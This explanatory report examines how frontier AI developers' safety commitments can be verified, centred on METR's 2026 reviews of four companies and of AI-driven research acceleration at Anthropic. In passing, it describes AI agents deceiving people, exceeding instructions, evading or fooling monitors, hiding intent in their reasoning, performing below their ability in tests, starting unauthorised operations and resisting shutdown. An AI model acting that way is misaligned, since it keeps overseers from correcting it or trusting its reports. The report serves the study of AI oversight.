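# Verifying shared safety measures among frontier AI developers in different countries

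## What frontier AI developers have promised and what checking it requires

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China has DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), among others, and France has Mistral. The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) put it at one year behind the best existing systems. The leading Chinese companies fall within that boundary. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run the model. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

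Many of these companies have promised similar precautions against the same dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Outsiders who want to know whether a company keeps its promise must rely mostly on what the company says. Checking is even harder for a government or competitor in another country, which cannot send in a regulator from its own country.

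### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the promise with the widest membership, on 21 May 2024, when the UK and South Korea opened an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which include most of the big American developers, Mistral, Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by a summit in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each framework had to name the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

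Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. Twelve of them have published a framework. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and developers, keeps a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 it named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. The count was still twelve in September 2026 (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026).

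The Seoul commitments remain the main text that both Chinese and American developers have signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a safety framework, though five signatories from elsewhere hadn't either. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed. Newer pledges have a narrower membership. All six companies behind the White House accord of September 2026, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, are American. So are the five companies LaCasse named in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* as signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development announced in December 2026.

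*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores. For anyone checking compliance, vague wording is a bigger problem than low scores. Companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the decisive points, such as whether to pause development, so almost any conduct fits the text.

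Developers also revise their commitments. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and mid-2026, according to the index in METR's *Published company policies*. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by several developers and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of these revisions missed 30% of the material changes on a lenient reading and 64% on a strict one, which requires the account to say in which direction a commitment moved. Developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A language model did most of the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

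According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model nears a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is not a neutral source, since it has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. But Stelling and colleagues had also found commitments that weakened between versions.

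Revising a framework now has legal consequences. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must send each update to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues remark that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

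It is harder to establish whether companies do what they wrote. The closest thing to a broad survey, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scores 16 companies on an earlier set of promises from 2023. OpenAI scored 83.3%, and the average was 53%. On the promise to protect model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The scores are based on what the companies disclosed, so a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, and readers can't tell the two apart from public documents.

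### Verification, testing and transparency

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the party making the claim cannot freely choose or alter. The usual definitions are looser. Brundage and colleagues describe it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the check should not compromise the AI system's security or reveal proprietary information. The condition about evidence belongs in the definition because companies usually hold the evidence, and a developer that picks which test logs to hand over can show only what it wants to show.

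Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework are fully in operation. Publishing this statement is a form of transparency, since readers can quote it back to the company later. An outside laboratory might then test how the model behaves by sending it dangerous requests and counting the refusals. Neither step verifies the claim, because that would require someone to check that each safeguard works in the product customers use, with the freedom to choose where to look.

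Testing can help with verification. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that have tested advanced models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems the two bodies found. But a test supports a claim about a product only if the released model is the same one that was tested. Developers constantly adjust the filters, instructions and tools around a model, and even a small change to these can alter what the model does. Some models may also perform below their real ability during tests.

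More transparency would be of limited help because some details should stay private, such as exactly how a model could assist with a chemical weapon, and others take expert judgement to interpret.

Interest in verification extends beyond the West. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as well as British and French institutions, assessed how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on evaluation, verification and compliance. The report's recommendations include coordinated verification, so that outsiders can compare safety commitments and follow them over time. The report does not bind the contributors' employers, but Chinese companies that have published no safety framework took part in a call to verify such frameworks.

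### Models, practices and quantities

How hard a promise is to verify depends on what it is about. Some promises concern a property of the model, some a company practice, and some a quantity, most often computing power.

| What the claim is about | Example of a claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence | Why the holder keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A property of a model | The released model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | Expert tests of the released version, with its safeguards on and off | The developer has the version without safeguards; governments have some of the knowledge about threats | The tests could guide an attacker, and the model is the company's main asset |
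| A practice of a company | Managers followed the release procedure before launch | Release checklists, records of decisions and objections, interviews with staff | The developer | The records reveal unreleased products and internal disputes, and could serve in a lawsuit |
| A quantity | No training run used more than an agreed amount of computing power | A full inventory of chips and a log of their use, compared with physical measurements such as power draw | The developer and the owners of the data centres | The figures show rivals, and rival states, what the company can build and when |

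Model properties seem the easiest to check, since anyone with access can run a test. After its failing grade in the safety index, Mistral told Axios that independent experts can scrutinise its models because they are open-weight. This is a fair point about the models, but experts cannot tell from published weights how the company decided to release them or how much computing power it used. Testing can also prove that a dangerous capability is present much more easily than that one is absent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even developers cannot reliably verify many properties of their own models, because methods for reading a model's inner workings are still too weak.

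Practices leave records, but the company writes them. A checker has to compare one record with another and talk to the people involved.

Some of the evidence for checking promises about quantities is physical. Large training runs need thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A checker may therefore be able to get evidence from a chip supplier, a data-centre owner or a power meter instead of relying on the developer alone. The obvious way for a developer to avoid these checks is to rent computing capacity in another country.

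### Trade secrets and classified information

A company may share its trade secrets with whomever it likes, on terms it negotiates, and companies often do. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" reads the other side's confidential files and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI developers can similarly let evaluators work on the premises, on monitored computers, under a non-disclosure agreement. Developers have reason to worry about leaks, since thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. But because developers are free to refuse access, they can also set its conditions. Brundage and colleagues observe that access usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

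Classified information belongs to a government, so a company that holds it cannot waive the restrictions on sharing it. If a government agency tests a model against classified knowledge of how weapons work, the developer may learn that its model failed and be unable to say so, even to an auditor it has hired. A company can share trade secrets with a party in another country under a contract, but sharing classified material requires the government's permission, which a rival state is least likely to get. A single check often involves both kinds of secrecy, as when a government uses classified questions to test a company's proprietary model.

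### The four AI Assurance Levels

Checks vary in depth, and readers of the results need to know how deep a check went. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. An audit here is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The lower two levels are meant to catch mistakes and carelessness, and the upper two are meant to catch lying as well.

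An AAL-1 audit covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an interface, can switch some safety filters on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The audit mostly relies on the company's statements without checking them, and would not detect an undisclosed model or deliberate concealment. The authors guessed that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and believed that some recent assessments had already reached this level.

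An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditor gets partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. It reruns some of the company's tests to check the reported results, and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers get. The auditor still has to trust that the samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

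An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company for several years. Auditors have full access to every model and may examine any decision as managers make it. An auditor could then say that no undisclosed training run above a given size took place, but would still have to assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. AAL-4 removes those assumptions too. Several independent teams make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and rely on hardware that produces signed records of what it computed. A company could still cheat by a method no expert has thought of, or by exploiting an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

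In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 within months. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought they might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon. Some of the obstacles were technical. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor must account for all of a company's computing power, which nobody could do reliably. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that can run a test without exposing the model or the questions, had worked only in trials on small systems. Experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief also disagreed about verification hardware that rival states could rely on, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never. Other obstacles were institutional. AAL-3 requires auditors whom the audited company does not pay and an oversight body that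 reads their unredacted reports, and the authors were still asking policymakers to create such a body. Several of the authors work for organisations that would carry out these audits and could benefit from the authors' recommendation of more of them.

Agreements between states would need the highest level of this scale, AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues designed it with arms control in mind and named cooperation between the United States and China on safety standards as a possible use. They expected it to require auditors with security clearances, possibly from more than one country, because a US clearance would do little to reassure the Chinese government. The scheme also has a gap, since it covers closed models and, by their account, only part of it applies to the open-weight models that Mistral and several leading Chinese developers release.

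## METR's review of four companies in early 2026

In early 2026 METR put four competing American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, through the same review at the same time. It examined the companies themselves, specifically the risk from the AI agents that their own staff use, whereas outside evaluators had usually tested one model at a time, around its release. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR's public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), came out on 19 May. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, called it the first industry-wide independent assessment of loss-of-control risks.

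METR had worked towards this for some time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post, quotes METR describing its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, in which the companies had made no commitment to give access. METR's *Progress Report* (autumn 2025) contains a more ambitious plan to assess each company periodically and combine the results into public reports on whether the industry as a whole risked losing control of its AI systems in the near term.

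### The steps of the review

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to what it confirmed was its most capable internal model or models, but METR had only the company's word for this. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This text is useful to evaluators because a model may write down an intention there that never appears in its answer. In experiments METR had described the year before, models trying to evade a monitor nearly always stated their plan in their reasoning.

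Each company also answered METR's questions about things that testing a model can't settle, such as how its staff used AI agents, how it monitored those agents, and how fast its models were improving.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. After those decisions, METR wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies an unfinished draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but the agreements gave the companies no right to approve the report or stop it.

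The lack of a veto was new, since earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. But in October, five months after the four-company report, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under different terms. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future, but the case shows that a developer's concession in one contract doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

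METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept it going if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues for reviewing a company periodically instead of reviewing each model when it goes on sale. Staff may already be using a model for important work before its release, and the safety of that use depends partly on the company's monitoring, which a test of the model alone would miss. A common assessment window also lets the evaluator ask every company the same questions about the same few weeks. This thoroughness delayed publication until May, nine weeks after the window ended in March. The delay matters because METR expected agents' ability to resist a shutdown to increase substantially within months.

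### Which evidence the companies controlled

METR produced some of the evidence itself. It ran four of its own benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and two from elsewhere, and it gave the agents eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. A company could hardly influence these results except by supplying a weaker model or one that performed below its ability.

Other evidence depended on what the companies told METR. To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, METR collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. Some came from published reports or from cheating in METR's own tests, but the companies shared others privately, and a company could have withheld its most embarrassing incident. METR also used the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.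 Those statements matter because a model that has learned to write reassuring reasoning is much harder to monitor by reading it. METR had a partial check from its own experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be.

METR also had more in-depth evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies, because a METR researcher had spent three weeks there trying to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately from the review, and METR hoped to arrange similar projects elsewhere.

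The review is hard to place on the scale of AI Assurance Levels. It covered whole companies and their internal models, which is more than the lowest level, AAL-1, requires. But it resembles AAL-1 in that METR took many of the companies' statements on trust, and a company that wanted to hide a model could probably have done so.

### Silent exit

METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The most important reason is that a company could leave on any grounds before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. Approval came after the private report, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay in the review.

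An invented example shows roughly how much this can distort the result. Suppose ten companies join a review and three have a serious failing. The evaluator finds 80% of such failings, or 2.4 on average. If no company could leave, the evaluator would report failings at 24% of the companies, compared with the true figure of 30%. Now suppose half of the companies with a known failing leave silently. On average 1.2 leave and 1.2 stay, so the report covers 8.8 companies, and the share with a known failing drops to 1.2 ÷ 8.8, or about 14%.

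More generally, if the evaluator finds a failing at a share *f* of the companies, and a fraction *q* of those companies leave, the share in the public report is

*f*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *fq*).

When all of them leave, *q* is 1 and the reported share is zero, even if the evaluator's tests are perfect. So better testing alone can't solve the problem. Departures for innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff time, would not bias the result this way, but readers can't ask about the cause of a departure they don't know about.

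Publishing the number of companies that joined would help a lot. If readers of the invented report knew that ten had started, they could count each missing company as a possible failure. But there are few frontier developers. If an evaluator announced that five companies had joined and four had finished, journalists would probably identify the fifth within days, making its exit public.

METR named the four participants in its executive summary but did not state whether any other company had started the review. Even if none had, the withdrawal rule could still have affected the outcome. A company could withdraw, along with all its non-public information, while METR was still negotiating with it over what to disclose. That gives an evaluator a reason not to press too hard.

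### Redactions and missing comparisons

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. At the top of the report, METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it noted. But it also disclosed that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it had not flagged these individually.

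This is better than an unexplained gap because readers know the rule, but they can't check how METR applied it. Someone who doubts one of METR's conclusions might be convinced by the sort of detail that a company removed. A foreign government would have to trust an American nonprofit's judgment of what was relevant.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This does little harm to METR's goal of reporting on whether the industry as a whole is dangerous, but it is a serious drawback for anyone checking a promise that several companies share. A company that slows down or spends money to keep such a promise wants to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and it can't learn that from an average over four companies. METR had asked all four the same questions about the same month, so it was unusually well placed to compare them.

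METR also disclosed that it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". A careful editor might make the same cuts, but METR did not say that it had held flattering claims to the same standard, and it mentioned the omissions while describing how its relationships with the companies had affected its work.

### Why the evaluator needs the companies' goodwill

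The companies have little financial influence over METR. It takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes mostly from foundations and individual donors, and the August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. However, the companies do give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its evaluations and research.

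METR can test a published model without the developer's permission. It evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family this way in 2025, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists those evaluations as having had no company involvement. But no outsider can examine a company's unreleased models or its monitoring of internal agents without permission, and those were the subject of the 2026 review. None of the four participants was a Chinese developer. Without a Chinese company's permission, METR could reproduce some of the capability tests, at least on open-weight models, but almost none of the rest of the review.

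METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit option, and smaller decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for which redactions to contest. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right about the balance of power, although each company did receive a detailed outside assessment of its own agents.

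Critics have raised the same concern about METR's later work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that access for organisations like METR remained at the companies' discretion, and contrasted this with the stricter independence of bank examiners. It also cited METR's admission in May that some of its people are socially close to people who work for AI developers. A METR staff member replied that the organisation considers it extremely important to minimise such pressures, which is why it refuses the companies' money and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations. Knowing the terms lets readers discount a report accordingly, but it doesn't give the evaluator any more power to demand documents.

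Secrecy inside METR adds to the difficulty for outsiders. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) allows only the researchers directly involved to know about a non-public model, and requires them to refer to it by an animal codename even when both people in a conversation know which company made it. Staff may comment on companies only from public information. They also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, since a denial about one company can reveal an arrangement with another. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, and believed that the attackers had reached no sensitive information in either. The secrecy rules make sense for an organisation that holds four rivals' secrets, but they also make it unlikely that anyone would learn informally about a silent exit or an unmarked redaction.

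### The case for starting on these terms

METR defended the pilot as a first step, made without an established template. It reported more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. It said this access allowed it to put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR stood by its conclusions despite the pilot's limitations, and it wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

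Another argument for silent exit is that companies with failings might refuse to join without it. Suppose that, in the invented example, the evaluator had announced every departure, and the three companies with failings had suspected trouble and refused to join. The evaluator would then have reviewed seven sound companies and reported no failings. Under silent exit, it finds 2.4 of the three failings on average, tells the affected companies, and reports half of those failings to the public. The public figure of 14% is misleading, but it is closer to the truth than zero. This argument applied in 2026 only if the four companies would have refused stricter terms, which is hard to know from outside.

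METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, stressing that the views were personal, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should start by producing and publishing far more evidence, which the industry could later use to develop standards precise enough to check. If that's right, a report with many new facts is worth having even when the companies could have withdrawn from the review.

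In the same essay, Cotra argued that readers will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but as far as possible they shouldn't have to trust its scientific judgement. They should be able to see the evidence and reach their own view. Publishing the evidence also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. The Frontier Risk Report meets this demanding standard only in part. It contains a great deal of evidence, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement about the unmarked redactions.

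These compromises would be easier to accept if later rounds had stricter rules. In May METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, but as of 5 December it had not announced that the process had begun. A second round could be under way in private, given how METR treats information about its relationships with companies. Since the four-company review, METR has listed one more risk assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026, and the new assessment on its home page covers only Anthropic. METR has also published a proposal for how developers could work with it to give the public better evidence about loss of control. It covers companies' internal incidents, whether agents could cause serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

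## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* paraphrases the threshold as the point when Anthropic's AI accelerates research so much that two years of progress fit into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one. The threshold serves as an early warning because a company in this loop has less and less time to test each model before it starts work on its successor.

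In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Benzinga (2026) reported that the factor compared Anthropic's actual pace with its expected pace without AI, and that the company had lowered its confidence in the claim. Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing a large majority of the code in the company's products, and the most concrete tests of research ability had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automated AI research, so Anthropic was measuring itself against a threshold it had recently revised.

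METR spent the next eleven weeks investigating the claim. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of research.

### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

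METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. In these reports, Anthropic makes a case for how dangerous its models are, and METR judges whether the argument holds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, covered the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed. Anthropic had shown METR both the full and redacted drafts, so METR knew what the public version would leave out.

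In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the version of 11 February. METR again saw the unredacted text, and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though some places needed more analysis. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published its reviews of both before the public could read the revision. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match, and promised to revise its opinion if the two differed in any way that mattered.

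In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported finding roughly that.

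METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows why the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, since a company has nothing to redact if it never puts its evidence in the report. The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

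The unredacted October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues is a similar case. METR took on that work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, so the reviewers may have seen little confidential information that would need redacting.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. As usual, METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

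The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the evidence it saw. METR had test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers. It also had historical figures on Anthropic's training efficiency, computing power use, staff numbers, code output and spending on running AI agents. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with key staff, on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic declined a few data requests.

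This was far more than METR had expected to get, but nearly all of it came from Anthropic's own records. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models, so it had to take their scores as given. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback on METR's. METR considered them the company's best-informed people on the subject, so they were very useful but also hard to contradict. An evaluator can compare this many kinds of records with one another, and falsifying them all consistently would be laborious for a company, but rerunning even a few of the tests would have been a stronger check.

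Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. METR was free to report that the check had been dropped, which was an improvement on the four-company review, where companies could withdraw without this being made public. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

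### How the capability index works

Anthropic tracks its models' overall capability with the AECI, its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, says the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A model doesn't have to take every benchmark, because the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together.

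In a standard form of the method, a model with capability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Let *a* be 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty then scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. But a model four units above the difficulty already scores 98%, and the next unit adds only about one percentage point. This is what saturation looks like, and it makes the best models the hardest to measure, because only a few very difficult tests still separate them.

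To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores over time, fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. METR found this ratio, which means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old rate.

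Unreleased models had a large effect on METR's result. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date most Anthropic employees got access to each one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, including the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. They also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. Someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that the trend hadn't changed much.

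The estimate depends heavily on how METR did the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, which also draws on redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

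The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or which scale to use. Capability has no natural unit, so an analyst has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption moved the estimate between 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, and 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

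METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

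The trend alone isn't enough to establish why AI progress has sped up, because a new kind of model can speed it up even if people do all the research. Epoch AI tested public data for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had probably played a large part when the change began in late 2025. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought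 hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, staff also used emoji reactions in the company's chat system to estimate how much more productive AI made them. The average for the most capable internal model was about twelve times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a lower figure in April. It argued that, read straightforwardly, a fourfold gain would mean AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having its employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast, which it considered very unlikely.

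Even if the figure of twelve is accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. If AI made half of the work on a new model twelve times faster and left the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged, the whole project would take 54% as long, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

The cause of the speed-up matters for the threshold, because Anthropic's claim in August was about the speed-up due to AI, whereas the index measures progress from all causes. On METR's central figures, the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. The rate without AI would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is still below two. With an overall rate of 3, which METR also considered possible, the same calculation gives 2.1. This is only one simple way to divide the speed-up between AI and other causes, and METR's own view rested on evidence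 that readers don't have. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### The public and private versions of the August report

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, addresses what Anthropic told the public in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

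Anthropic had given METR a private version of the August report, and Brinsa describes how the two versions differed. The private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

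The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but it gave a plain negative when the result was too close to call. The difference between 1.97 and 2, the threshold at which Anthropic's policy calls for stronger precautions, is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

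Commercial secrecy does not easily explain this omission. A rival would learn nothing about training methods from an admission that the factor may already be above two, and Anthropic let METR disclose this in November. By then the public had relied on the August wording for almost twelve weeks, and Anthropic had finished training at least one more model in that time.

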